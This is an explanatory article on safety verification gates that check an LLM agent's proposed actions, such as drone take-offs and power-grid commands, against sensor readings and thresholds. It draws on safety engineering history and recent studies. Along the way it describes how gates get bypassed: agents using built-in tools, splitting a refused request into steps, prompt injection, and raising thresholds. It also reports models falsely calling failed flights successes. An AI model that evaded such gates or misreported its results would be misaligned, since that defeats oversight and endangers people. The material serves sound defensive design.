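# Safety verification nodes: how sensor readings and thresholds decide whether an AI agent's action may run

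## What a safety gate does and where the idea comes from

A safety gate is a verification step that runs after an AI agent proposes an action and before the action is executed. The gate reads sensors and records, compares them with limits, and then approves the action, refuses it, or passes the decision to a person. Engineers use gates where a wrong action moves something physical, such as a drone, a crane, or the switches of a power grid, and where nobody can guarantee that the agent will propose only safe actions. In an agent's software pipeline, this step is called a "safety verification node".

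For example, a company might inspect tall structures by drone, using an AI agent to plan the flights and issue commands through software tools. The agent is built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It proposes a flight at a height of 60 m. The manufacturer rates the drone for winds of up to 12 m/s. An anemometer, which measures wind speed, stands on a 10 m mast near the take-off point. The flight may start only if the wind is low enough.

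### One pass through the loop

The agent sends a request to start a flight at a given place, at 60 m, for fifteen minutes. This makes the agent the proposer. A fixed script or a human dispatcher could also be the proposer, and the gate would treat the request the same way.

The gate then gathers its evidence, meaning the readings, records and model predictions it will use to decide. Here it fetches the latest anemometer reading, the time of that reading and the aircraft's wind rating. It gets all of these itself and does not use any claim in the agent's request that the wind is calm.

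The gate then compares the anemometer reading with a trip value and blocks the flight if the reading reaches it. The limit is 12 m/s at the aircraft, but the anemometer sits 50 m lower, and wind usually strengthens with height. When the mast reads 11 m/s, the wind where the drone will fly can be well over 12 m/s. The trip value is therefore set below 12 m/s, low enough to keep the true wind at the aircraft within the limit.

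The gate then approves, refuses or escalates the request. If it approves, it forwards the command to the autopilot and the drone takes off. If it refuses, the drone stays on the ground, which is the safe state in this example, and the agent receives the reason. If it escalates, it holds the flight and refers the decision to a person. When the anemometer sends no reading, a gate that fails closed refuses because it could not complete the check. An approval covers one request at one moment, so if the agent submits another request an hour later, the gate needs a fresh reading.

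### Two kinds of error

A gate makes an unsafe approval when it approves an unsafe flight, and a false refusal when it refuses a safe one. Suppose the company logs 1,000 requests and later determines the true wind at 60 m for each. The counts below are invented.

| True wind at the aircraft | Gate approved | Gate refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 12 m/s (100 requests) | 10 (unsafe approvals) | 90 |
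| 12 m/s or less (900 requests) | 860 | 40 (false refusals) |

This gate made 950 correct decisions out of 1,000, an accuracy of 95%. It approved 10 of the 100 unsafe requests, an unsafe-approval rate of 10%, and refused 40 of the 900 safe requests, a false-refusal rate of 4.4%.

A more lenient gate, with the error counts swapped, approves 40 of the unsafe flights and refuses only 10 of the safe ones. Its accuracy is also 95%, but it lets four times as many drones fly in wind they cannot handle. A gate that approved every request regardless of the anemometer reading would still be 90% accurate, because nine in ten requests were safe.

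Accuracy also depends on the share of requests that are unsafe, which can change with the weather. In a stormy month when half of the requests are unsafe, the cautious gate in the table would score about 93% and the lenient one about 79%, even though each gate's two error rates would be unchanged. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a study of gates for power-grid agents, therefore reports the two rates separately. It counts a request that the gate sends to a human operator as a rejection.

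The separate rates still depend on how hard the requests are, so a quoted rate means little without a description of the requests used to measure it. Xia deliberately placed every test request close to the voltage limit, where a small error changes the verdict. The same gate should show better rates on ordinary traffic, where most requests are far from any limit.

### From machine guards to aircraft

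The idea of a safety gate is older than AI. The oldest similar device is the machine interlock, which keeps a press from starting until its guard is closed or cuts power to a robot cell when someone opens the gate. A switch detects whether the guard or gate is closed, and the machine can run only if it is, whatever the operator thinks of the danger. Operators can bypass interlocks, though, and many accident reports involve one who did so deliberately to get on with the work.

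Process plants extended the idea from a single switch to a whole system. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with preset limits, and valves or breakers that shut the process down. If a vessel overheats, for instance, the system cuts off its heating fuel. Engineers normally keep this system separate from the controller that runs the plant day to day. The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, puts reducing common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once, first among the reasons for this separation. If the controller and safety system share a pressure sensor and it sticks, the controller overfills the vessel and the safety system doesn't detect the problem.

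One of the design criteria set by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also requires protection systems to be separate from control systems. Another requires the protection system to fail into a safe state if it loses power or connection, which is failing closed under an older name. *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* argues from Canadian nuclear practice that a separate safety system can also stay small enough for people to understand, because it handles only safety. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, likewise advises plants to prefer simple technical measures to complex ones.

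Plant engineers could examine the controller they were guarding against, but the computer scientist Lui Sha asked what to do when the main component is too complicated to verify. His answer was to have a simple, trusted part limit what the complex, untrusted part can do. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*, Sha and his colleagues introduced the name "Simplex architecture" in 1998, and Sha set out the principle in 2001 under the phrase "using simplicity to control complexity".

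Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They let the fast program run under three restraints:

- It may rearrange the items in the list but cannot add, delete or alter any.
- When it finishes, a checker runs once through the list to confirm that the items are in order.
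- If the timer runs out or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead.

The combined system always produces a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a human did the sorting.

The argument works because checking that a list is in order is far easier than putting it in order. Physical control is harder to check, since often no one can tell whether a steering command is the correct one. Sha therefore checks a weaker condition, which is whether the system would still be inside its stability margin after the command. The check rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, even though they may not be correct. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the long-proven control laws of the 747. The sophisticated controller should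 keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can stabilise. The wind gate follows the same logic. It checks only that the flight would stay inside the limit, not whether the inspection is a good idea or whether 60 m is the best height for it.

Someone still has to work out which commands might lead to crossing a limit, even several steps later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automated this work for controllers that learn by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield is a program computed in advance from a written safety rule and a coarse model of the surroundings. It can act before the learner chooses, by offering only safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

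Their example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. The open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and each setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear on the valve. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can be closed again. A tank at 94 litres could reach 100 and break the rule, while one at 93 could reach only 99. So the shield stops the valve from opening above 93 litres, even though 94 is still within the limit.

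Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, according to its model, the action could end in a violation. The shield may still block many actions that would be safe in the real tank, because a coarse model has to include inflows that seldom happen.

Aviation turned the pattern into a standard. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes run-time assurance for aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning any component that has not gone through aviation's usual design checks. An input manager screens the incoming data, and a safety monitor tracks the complex function or the aircraft. When a reading passes a threshold, a switch transfers control to a recovery function, a simpler routine that keeps the aircraft safe.

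The standard's best-known example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, which takes control when impact is imminent, flies a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. The untrusted component here is the pilot, who may on rare occasions be disoriented or unconscious.

F3269 addresses some points that earlier versions of the idea left to the engineer. It separates the bound that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor steps in, which corresponds to the difference between limit and trip value. It advises designers to set that threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays acceptable. It also restricts the arrangement to conditions for which the designer has both a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it. The drone on the ground can recover easily by staying where it is, but a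 drone already at 60 m when the wind rises has no equally easy option.

### What changes when a language model proposes

In theory, Sha's argument applies to a language model as it does to a pilot or a sorting program, because all three are untrusted components. But the older designs relied on some assumptions that no longer hold.

The water-tank learner has only two actions, open and close, but a language-model agent composes its own requests from a long list of tools, with arguments and sequences that the gate's designer may not have anticipated. If the gate refuses the 60 m flight, for example, the agent might next propose a take-off to 20 m, where the wind is acceptable, and then a climb to 60 m as a separate action. Both requests would pass if the designer applied the wind rule only to take-offs. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies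 and found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on such agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. F3269's rule about coverage suggests a partial remedy, which is to refuse any type of action the gate has no check for, although this causes more false refusals.

The agent also chooses its actions by reading text, and other people can write some of that text. An inspection order, a web page or a maintenance note can carry a planted instruction, an attack called prompt injection. *TwinGridShield* (2026), which describes a gate for power-grid agents, assumes an adversary who controls the language the agent reads and knows which commands exist, but cannot operate the equipment directly. Such an adversary makes no difference to a check that is right in every case, like Sha's sorting checker, but a large difference to a gate with a 10%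 unsafe-approval rate. In the invented log, the weather happened to make 100 of the 1,000 requests unsafe. An attacker can make the agent submit unsafe requests repeatedly and can choose the kind that the gate tends to miss.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports that language models in simulated drone missions described half of the failed flights (62 of 124) as successes. A gate's decision often depends on what has already happened, such as whether the last flight landed or whether someone changed the battery. The gate has to get those facts from telemetry or from a person, because the agent's own report is unreliable when something has gone wrong.

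### The assumption underneath

All of these designs assume that the gate's inputs match the true state of the world. Xia makes this point about Simplex and shielding, but it applies to the others too. The interlock works only if a closed switch means a closed guard. The shield receives labels such as "level above 99" and cannot check them. Its proof also no longer holds if the tank behaves in a way the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count every such case as a win for the controller, because they require the shield to work only where the model is correct. *TwinGridShield* explicitly excludes incorrect measurements and outdated records of how the grid is connected.

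F3269 goes furthest towards addressing the problem because it requires a component that screens data. This component, the input manager, discards impossible values, checks readings against known behaviour and may use voting to compare redundant sensors. The safety monitor then relies on whatever the input manager passes along. A range check will reject a compass heading of 400 degrees but accept a heading of 90 degrees from an aircraft that is pointing north.

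Sha's sorting checker avoids this difficulty because it reads every item in the list directly. The wind gate reads a number that an instrument produced, a radio link carried and a database stored. Suppose ice has slowed the anemometer, so that the mast reports 5 m/s while the wind at 60 m is blowing at 14 m/s. The agent looks up the wind, finds 5 m/s and proposes the flight. The gate fetches its own copy of the reading, also finds 5 m/s, applies its rule correctly and approves the flight.

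## The path from proposal to actuator

A slowed anemometer can cause a working gate to approve an unsafe take-off, but a gate can also fail when every reading is correct. The take-off command may reach the autopilot by a route that bypasses the gate, or the command that arrives may differ from the one the gate approved. Preventing these failures depends more on how engineers arrange the software, credentials and messages around the gate than on what the gate computes.

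*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that help run computer networks. It separates the authority to propose a change from the authority to execute it, so an agent can draft a change it cannot apply. It also finds that the evidence becomes much less complete as agents get closer to making changes themselves.

### Routes around the gate

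The easiest mistake is to give the agent the safety gate as one more tool. If "check wind" is listed next to "take off", the agent decides whether to check the wind before taking off. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a gateway that authorises an agent's tool calls. The two agent programs in the test kept their own built-in tools for files and shell commands, and the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action without ever consulting the gateway.

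A gate also has to cover more than ordinary tool calls. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling agent software, lists retries, alternative credentials, direct calls to a software library, shell commands and background processes. Retries are easy to overlook, but if the radio software resends an unacknowledged take-off command, the drone may take off a minute after the wind check.

*ZeroGate* also suggests a test. An operator uses the agent's own credentials to send the command straight to the equipment, then stops the gate and checks whether any other process can send it. If the drone takes off in either case, the gate is not binding.

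It is hard to know whether a gate covers every path. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds a gate into an operating system, counted 59 paths from the agent to the system and found that the gate covered 43 of them. Its earlier claim of 123 paths with complete coverage was then withdrawn.

### Keys and thresholds

An agent that holds a key the autopilot accepts can bypass the gate. In Kodathala's design, the agent refers to a secret such as this key only by name, and the gateway supplies the secret after authorising the call. A planted instruction may still lead the agent to attempt a flight, but the agent has no key to command the drone directly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise makes its gateway the only route to the equipment, so no action gets there unless the gateway admits it, whatever text the model produces.

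The thresholds need the same protection. Otherwise, an agent could raise a threshold that blocked its request and ask again. Kodathala keeps the rules on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so the agent can neither read nor change them.

### Types, units and ranges

If a user asks an agent to "raise the temperature to 72", the agent may send 72 to a heater that expects degrees Celsius. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) uses this example to argue that every number in a command should have a declared unit and a permitted range. In Yang's design, a program on the host computer checks the type and range of each argument before any byte reaches the device.

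Suppose the drone's take-off command accepts a height in metres between 0 and 120. An agent that works in feet would write 197 for the 60 m flight, and the range check would reject it. But if the agent means 60 feet and writes 60, the number passes the check and the drone flies more than three times as high as intended. Range checks cannot catch that mistake, so Yang also shows the model the unit in each tool's description.

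Yang collected 675 tool calls that five language models made in response to adversarial prompts about a smart lamp, and ran them through the checks. The models had already corrected most of the bad numbers, so the checks refused only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range category and 6% in the unit-confusion category. Permissions made a much larger difference. The models tried to reboot the lamp 138 times without permission, and the protocol refused every attempt, while two protocols without such permissions allowed them all. The checks added no measurable delay.

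### One approval for one action

An approval has to name the exact action. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a flight at 20 m and then send a command for 60 m. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, a reviewer can approve one specific call with all its arguments, such as one message to one recipient. The agent can use that approval only once, even if the attempt fails. This rule makes sense for a drone because a take-off command that returned an error may still have started the motors.

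*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties the approval to the state of the system. If the target, a value or the state changes, the old approval no longer counts. In the drone example, an approval would lapse if someone moved the aircraft to another take-off point.

The wording of a command also matters. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied agents' edits to program files. When the file had shifted by one line, edits that identified the text to replace by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text exactly either changed the right place or failed to apply.

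The result of a command like "Climb 40 m" depends on the drone's height when the command runs. If the gate approves it while the drone is at 20 m, but the drone has risen to 40 m by the time the command arrives, the drone will end up at 80 m instead of 60 m. "Climb to 60 m above the take-off point" gives the same result from either height.

### Missing readings and broken checks

A gate that fails open lets an action run when a fault, such as a missing sensor reading, prevents a proper check. Hex's *Drone.Safety*, the safety module of an open-source drone library, refuses take-off when the battery is below a set minimum. If the battery reading is missing, the code substitutes 100%, so the drone passes the check. The code also replaces a missing horizontal position with zero, and it skips the geofence check if nobody has set a geofence, which is a boundary the aircraft may not cross.

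By contrast, the gateway in *Bounded Agents* writes a record of each decision to a separate store and denies the action if it cannot reach the store. This causes more false refusals, because a fault in the record-keeping can ground a drone even in calm weather.

### How approvals age

Even a correct approval for the right action can be out of date by the time the drone acts on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks for language-model agents, such as handling email and bank payments. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something and later rely on it being unchanged.

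In the hypothetical timeline below, the wind is rising and each model turn takes 3 seconds. One design lets the agent ask for approval in advance, and the other applies the gate to the take-off command itself.

| Time | Wind reading | Approval in advance | Gate on the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.5 m/s below the trip value | The agent asks, and the gate approves | The agent plans the flight |
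| 3 s | 0.2 m/s below | The agent looks up the route | The agent looks up the route |
| 6 s | 0.1 m/s above | The agent sets the camera | The agent sets the camera |
| 9 s | 0.4 m/s above | The agent sends the command, and the drone takes off | The agent sends the command, and the gate takes a new reading and refuses |

The check belongs after the agent's last turn, with no further model call between the approval and the command. When Lilienthal and Hong merged the check and the action into a single tool, the average gap between the check and the action fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds, mainly because the model no longer had to read the result of the check before acting.

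If the radio link drops just after the gate approves a command, the command may wait in a queue for minutes and then go through. The approval therefore needs an expiry time, which the receiving equipment should enforce.

Power grids already have such a mechanism in select-before-operate, a procedure in the grid communication standard IEC 61850. The operator selects a switch and then has to send the operating command within a set time, as WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model* explains. A command that arrives too late fails, and the operator has to select the switch again. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) recommends this procedure against attackers who hold back a genuine command and release it later. Selecting first requires an extra exchange of messages. The study's simpler alternative is to put a timestamp in each command, which the device compares with its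 own clock.

An approval that was correct when issued can become wrong before the action runs. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happened in five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a job scheduler. After eight control steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals had become wrong, depending on the system. If a system acts every quarter of a second and a language model takes 2 seconds to approve an action, the approval is already eight steps old.

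They propose a lifetime that depends on the situation:

lifetime = distance from the threshold ÷ average recent change per step

If the wind reading is 2 m/s below the trip value and has been changing by 0.1 m/s each second, the approval lasts 20 seconds. If the reading is 0.5 m/s below the trip value and has been changing by 0.25 m/s each second, the approval lasts 2 seconds.

With this rule, the share of approvals that had become wrong after eight steps fell to between 0% and 1.8%. Shraga and colleagues compared the rule with a fixed deadline in the sensor network, where the deadline lowered the average performance score from −960 to −1,200 and the rule left it at −960. They measured this effect in only one of the five systems, and they tested the rule on approvals from a perfect checker rather than from a language model.

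The rule gives only an estimate, because its formula uses a recent average rate of wind change, and a sudden gust can exceed that rate. The age of an approval should count from when the wind was measured, because a reading can already be old when it reaches the gate. No expiry time for a take-off approval can cover a fifteen-minute flight, so a person or an automated system has to keep checking the wind after the drone takes off.

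### DroneServer

The most detailed test of such a gate on drones comes from Ramos Silva and Burke. Their software, DroneServer, lets a language model fly a drone through 98 tools. It works with ArduPilot and PX4, the two main open-source autopilots. The model never sends anything to the aircraft directly. Each tool call goes to the server, which checks the following in order:

1. whether the client has logged in and may issue this kind of command
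2. the current state of the vehicle
3. how dangerous the command is
4. whether the client is sending commands too often
5. a confirmation code, for destructive commands
6. the limits on altitude, speed and coordinates
7. the geofence
8. any other preconditions for the command

When the server rejects a command, it returns the rule that applied and what the model could do instead. An internal error in the checks also blocks the command. If telemetry is out of date, the server rejects commands that start motion but still accepts those that recover the aircraft.

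Ramos Silva and Burke scored 1,010 simulated flights and 27 real ones, using flight records rather than the models' own accounts. In the main simulation campaign, eight of eleven models passed at least 90% of the six routine missions on ArduPilot, and seven did on PX4. One mission required the model to hover for about ten seconds. When the scoring included the hover time, only one model on ArduPilot and three on PX4 still reached 90%. The hovers lasted between 1.1 and 26.7 seconds, because a model has no clock and can only let time pass by making more tool calls. An agent therefore can't reliably enforce the expiry time of its own approvals.

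To test the geofence, the researchers ordered the models to fly to a point 50 km away, well outside it. In 48 of the 110 trials, the model declined and sent no command. In the other 62, the model sent the command and the server rejected it. No aircraft left the permitted zone. When the researchers flew the same mission through MAVLinkMCP, the older software they had developed into DroneServer, which has no geofence, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials. The 62 rejections are good evidence that this rule works, but they all came from the same mission, so they provide little evidence about other ways of crossing the boundary.

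The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, while one turn of a model took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, at least 5,000 times as long. Leaving out the gate would therefore save almost no time.

Refusals seldom caused a mission to fail. In 27 of the main campaign's routine flights, the server refused at least one command, and 22 of those flights still passed.

The 27 real flights used two small quadcopters in a netted cage, with a 3 m ceiling and a speed limit of 2 m/s. Of these flights, 25 passed. A safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the server or the model. In a separate demonstration, a script sent a command for an aircraft in flight to go to a point 30 m outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the aircraft held its position and later landed normally.

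Ramos Silva and Burke also read the transcripts of the 62 failed flights, out of 124, that the models had reported as successes. In 5 cases, the server wrongly reported that the mission was complete. In 23 more, the server's message was true but misleading. Usually the server answered "success" when the autopilot accepted a movement command, and the model treated this as confirmation that the drone had arrived. In the remaining 34 cases, nothing the server sent supported the model's claim. One model reported its mission complete while also reporting a position 1,209 m from the launch point. Separate messages for "accepted" and "finished" would remove one cause of these errors.

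One safeguard, the server's request for confirmation before a destructive command, did depend on the model. When the request went to a model under prompt injection, it did not restrain the model.

### The distance to F3269

Ramos Silva and Burke report that they wrote and ran all the tests themselves, including the 29 attack cases. The tests uncovered defects in the safety layer. One altitude check could have hidden a geofence breach, and one form of emergency stop could cut the motors without confirmation. They fixed both in August 2026, after flying some of the campaigns. The geofence covers only horizontal position, and commands from other ground-control software bypass the server.

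DroneServer follows the pattern of ASTM F3269, with the language model as the complex function and the server's checks as the safety monitor, but its developers do not claim that it meets the standard. The standard requires each safety component to reach the assurance level that a safety assessment sets. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor needs the same assurance level as the function it bounds. DroneServer is a research prototype, and nobody has done such an assessment for it.

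F3269 calls for a recovery function to take over, but DroneServer mostly just refuses the command. It intervenes on its own only when it is managing a whole mission, during which it polls the aircraft about every two seconds.

DroneServer checks whether its telemetry is recent, which is part of what F3269's input manager does. But Ramos Silva and Burke state that all their safety results assume the telemetry is correct. If the autopilot reported a position inside the fence while the drone was outside it, the server would run its checks on the false position.

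## What the verifier computes: fixed rules, predicted consequences and model judgement

When a take-off request reaches the safety gate, the gate has an exact command, a wind reading and the time of that reading. The verifier is the part of the gate that turns these into a verdict. It can apply fixed rules to the current readings, predict the state the action would lead to, or use a language model's judgement. A gate may use several verifiers on one request.

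### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that ordinary program code can evaluate from the command and the readings. For the drone, the rule compares the anemometer reading with the trip value. It needs a third outcome besides "true" and "false", because a missing or outdated reading can't establish either.

```
wind_ok(reading, now):
    if reading is missing               -> UNKNOWN
    if reading.speed is not a number    -> UNKNOWN
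    if now - reading.time > MAX_AGE     -> UNKNOWN
    if reading.speed < TRIP_VALUE       -> TRUE
    otherwise                           -> FALSE

decide(request):
    results = outcomes of all rules for this type of action
    if there are no results             -> REFUSE
    if any result is FALSE              -> REFUSE
    if any result is UNKNOWN            -> REFUSE or ESCALATE
    otherwise                           -> APPROVE
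```

The gate approves an action only if every rule returns TRUE, so an UNKNOWN prevents approval. A FALSE takes priority over an UNKNOWN, so if the wind is too strong, nobody needs to find out why the battery reading is missing. If the only problem is a failed anemometer, the gate might escalate, because a person at the site can measure the wind with a handheld instrument.

How a programmer phrases the rule also matters. "Approve if the wind is below the trip value" and "refuse if the wind is at or above the trip value" give the same verdict for every valid reading. But software may store a failed reading as a special value called "not a number", and under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, any less-than or greater-than comparison with that value is false. The first rule then withholds approval, while the second doesn't trigger a refusal, so the drone can take off.

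*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns written policies into rules for a gate, and distinguishes the same two forms of rule. A precondition blocks a tool call until its condition holds, and a prohibition blocks the call while its condition holds. When the relevant fact is missing, the precondition blocks the call and the prohibition lets it through, so the program favours preconditions for rules about a user's confirmation or authorisation.

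A language model reads each clause of the policy five times, each time proposing rules with conditions chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks whether each proposed rule can work, and the program keeps the rules that most of the runs agree on. No model takes part after that. The gate evaluates the finished rules against facts that come only from tool results and the user's own messages. If a planted instruction makes the agent claim that the user has approved a transfer, the gate does not treat that claim as a fact.

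The model's proposals needed those checks. It turned a clause about authenticating the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the login tools. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 rules that the model proposed for an airline and 7 of the 53 for a shop. When Yu and colleagues switched the checks off in a separate run, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

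They then tested the gate on simulated customer-service tasks, using a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations. With the gate, the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop. If one reads the policy as letting a single "yes" from the user cover several announced changes, the figures without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, both still higher than with the gate. Of the 40 violations that remained at the shop, 21 broke two clauses for which the program had produced no rule.

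A rule can also run exactly as written and still implement the policy incorrectly. Customers of the simulated airline cannot modify basic economy flights, so the program blocked the tool that modifies flights. That tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows even for basic economy, so the gate refused legitimate upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 refusals that the compiled rules would have made at the airline and could not reveal it. The mistake was found only when a language model checked a sample of the refusals against the full policy.

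### Rules that help the agent finish

A refusal can help an agent complete its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed four hand-written gates in front of the tools of the same simulated airline. The agent, GPT-4o mini, is a small model now well behind the best. It completed 29.6% of the tasks without the gates and 42.0% with them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points. In a second round with three times as many runs, the gain was 12.3 points.

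The gain comes from blocking mistaken actions that the tools would otherwise carry out without reporting an error. No tool had reported an error in 78% of the failures. For example, an agent might cancel a booking that the policy protects, and once the booking system carries out the command, the task can no longer succeed. Refusing the cancellation keeps the booking intact and gives the agent a reason, so it can look for a permitted alternative. A drone agent has less to gain because there is often no permitted alternative when the wind is too strong.

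In one task, the user gave false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts because the cancellation gate read the facts directly from the booking database. Agents without gates handled it correctly at most once.

Reddy and colleagues also checked each gate separately and found that nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 calls, all of them wrong. The gate for baggage charges blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were correct, and task success rose slightly when they removed it. Both gates always gave the same answer to the same input. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work at several levels, warns against relying on this repeatability, because a fixed check passes any error its condition does not cover.

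Two further results limit how widely the gain applies. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran that test only once. At the simulated shop, where the tools already refuse most forbidden calls, the gates brought no measurable benefit. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them. Their gates fail open, meaning that an action runs if the check itself fails, which is tolerable in a simulated booking system but a poor choice for a drone.

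*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules to the physical actions of a simulated household robot. About 250 lines of code require, for instance, that the robot find an object before picking it up and open a container before putting something inside. The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan, and it raised the share of steps that succeeded in the simulator by up to 11 percentage points. The code checks the whole plan before the robot moves, using its own record of the room, which it updates as if every earlier step had worked, so a fridge door that sticks shut would still be recorded as open.

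### Predicted consequences

Current readings are not always enough to decide whether an action is safe. Suppose a drone must land with at least 20% of its battery charge. It uses 2% a minute in calm air and 3.5% a minute in today's wind. A fifteen-minute flight that starts at 70% would end at 40% in calm air, but at 17.5% in today's wind. A fixed rule that requires 50% at take-off would allow the flight in both conditions, while a verifier that calculates the charge at landing would refuse it in today's wind.

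A verifier that predicts consequences uses a model of the equipment to compute the next state from the current state and the proposed action. It then compares the predicted state with the limits. Its weak point is the model, which may predict the wrong state without any sign of a fault.

*TwinGridShield* applies the method to power grids. Its release rule has two conditions:

release the command only if a has a valid form and f(x, a) is in S

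Here x is the current state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f is the model that predicts the next state, and S is the set of safe states. The gate first checks that the command names a real piece of equipment and contains permitted values. It then applies the command to a copy of the current state and calculates how much power would flow through each line. The predicted state belongs to S if:

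- the network stays connected and the calculation has a solution
- no line carries more than its rating
- every generator stays within its range
- the amount of demand that the action disconnects stays within set budgets

If any condition fails, the gate sends no command to the equipment. It lists the broken limits and refers the case to a person or to a separately certified controller.

The design comes with a guarantee that no released command takes the grid outside S. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

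1. Every command passes through the gate.
2. The equipment executes only commands that the gate has released.
3. The model predicts exactly every quantity that appears in the limits.

The proof relies on the gate releasing a command only if the predicted state is in S. By the third assumption, the predicted state is the actual one, and the first two rule out any other way for a command to reach the equipment. Engineers can do a lot to make the first two assumptions true by controlling credentials and closing off other routes, but the third is never strictly true of a physical system.

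### What the zero means

To test the gate, the study simulated a network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. A random generator stood in for a language model under attack and chose an unsafe action with 84% probability. In 500 trials, it proposed 421 unsafe actions, and the gate released none of them. A check that looked only at the format of commands released all 421, because every proposal was well-formed. A filter that searched the text for signs of an attack released 210. The full check took a median of 0.18 milliseconds.

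Zero unsafe releases is weak evidence of safety, because the gate and the scorer used the same model of the grid, with the same loads and line ratings. Suppose the model rates a line at 100 MW, but the line overheats above 80 MW. An action that sends 90 MW through it is unsafe, but the gate would approve it, and the scorer, using the same wrong rating, would count the approval as safe. The number of unsafe releases would stay at zero however wrong the rating was. The test could have revealed a programming error but found none. *TwinGridShield* likewise presents the result as evidence that the code follows its own rule.

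In a second experiment, the scorer and the gate used different values. In one version, the true demand at each node differed from the measured demand by a random amount. In the other, the true line ratings were all lower than those in the gate's model. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate approved.

| Size of the error | Random errors in demand | Line ratings too optimistic |
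|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 5% for demand, 5% for ratings | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| Up to 10% for demand, 10% for ratings | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| Up to 20% for demand, 20% for ratings | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The random errors in demand partly cancel out, since some nodes draw more power than the model assumes and others less. The rating errors all make overloaded lines look acceptable. A drone gate could have the same problem with an anemometer that always reads low, which is more dangerous than one that reads a little high or low at random.

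Even these figures come from a simplified test, in which the gate and the scorer still shared the same power-flow equations, which leave out voltage, and the gate applied no safety margin. The study proposes adding margins as a remedy, though they would cause more false refusals.

### Moving vehicles and lost hikers

A drone that is 2 m from a wall and flying towards it at 10 m/s is still in a safe place but cannot stop in time, much as the water tank at 94 litres could reach its limit before the valve closed. Control engineers handle this with a barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For the wall, h can be the remaining distance. The controller must satisfy

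rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. If α is 0.5 per second, the drone may approach the wall at up to 5 m/s from 10 m away, but at no more than 1 m/s from 2 m away. The permitted speed shrinks with the distance, so h never falls below zero.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, which has no connection with the household planner, adapted the idea to a language model that steers a drone chasing another drone among obstacles. The model gives its instructions as broad manoeuvres, and the drone may not follow the intended direction exactly. The verifier therefore treats each instruction as a cone of possible directions, for example 10 degrees to either side for precise tracking and 60 degrees for an emergency manoeuvre. It predicts the drone's position for the directions in the cone and calculates

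h = smallest distance to any obstacle − safety margin

using the direction that brings the drone closest to an obstacle. If that direction leaves 3 m of space and the margin is 1 m, h is 2 m and the instruction passes. If h is negative, control goes to a separate routine for avoiding obstacles.

In simulations with obstacles in random positions, 85% of flights with this check had no dangerous moment, compared with 45% without it. The drone also caught its target in 80% of flights, up from 70%. In another scenario, where the target flew in a straight line, the full system caught it in 90% of flights, and 92% of flights had no dangerous moment. In the first set of simulations, 15% of flights with the check still had a dangerous moment, although Zhao and colleagues describe the check as provably safe. Their proof applies to a mathematical model of the drone and to obstacles whose position and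 size the verifier already has.

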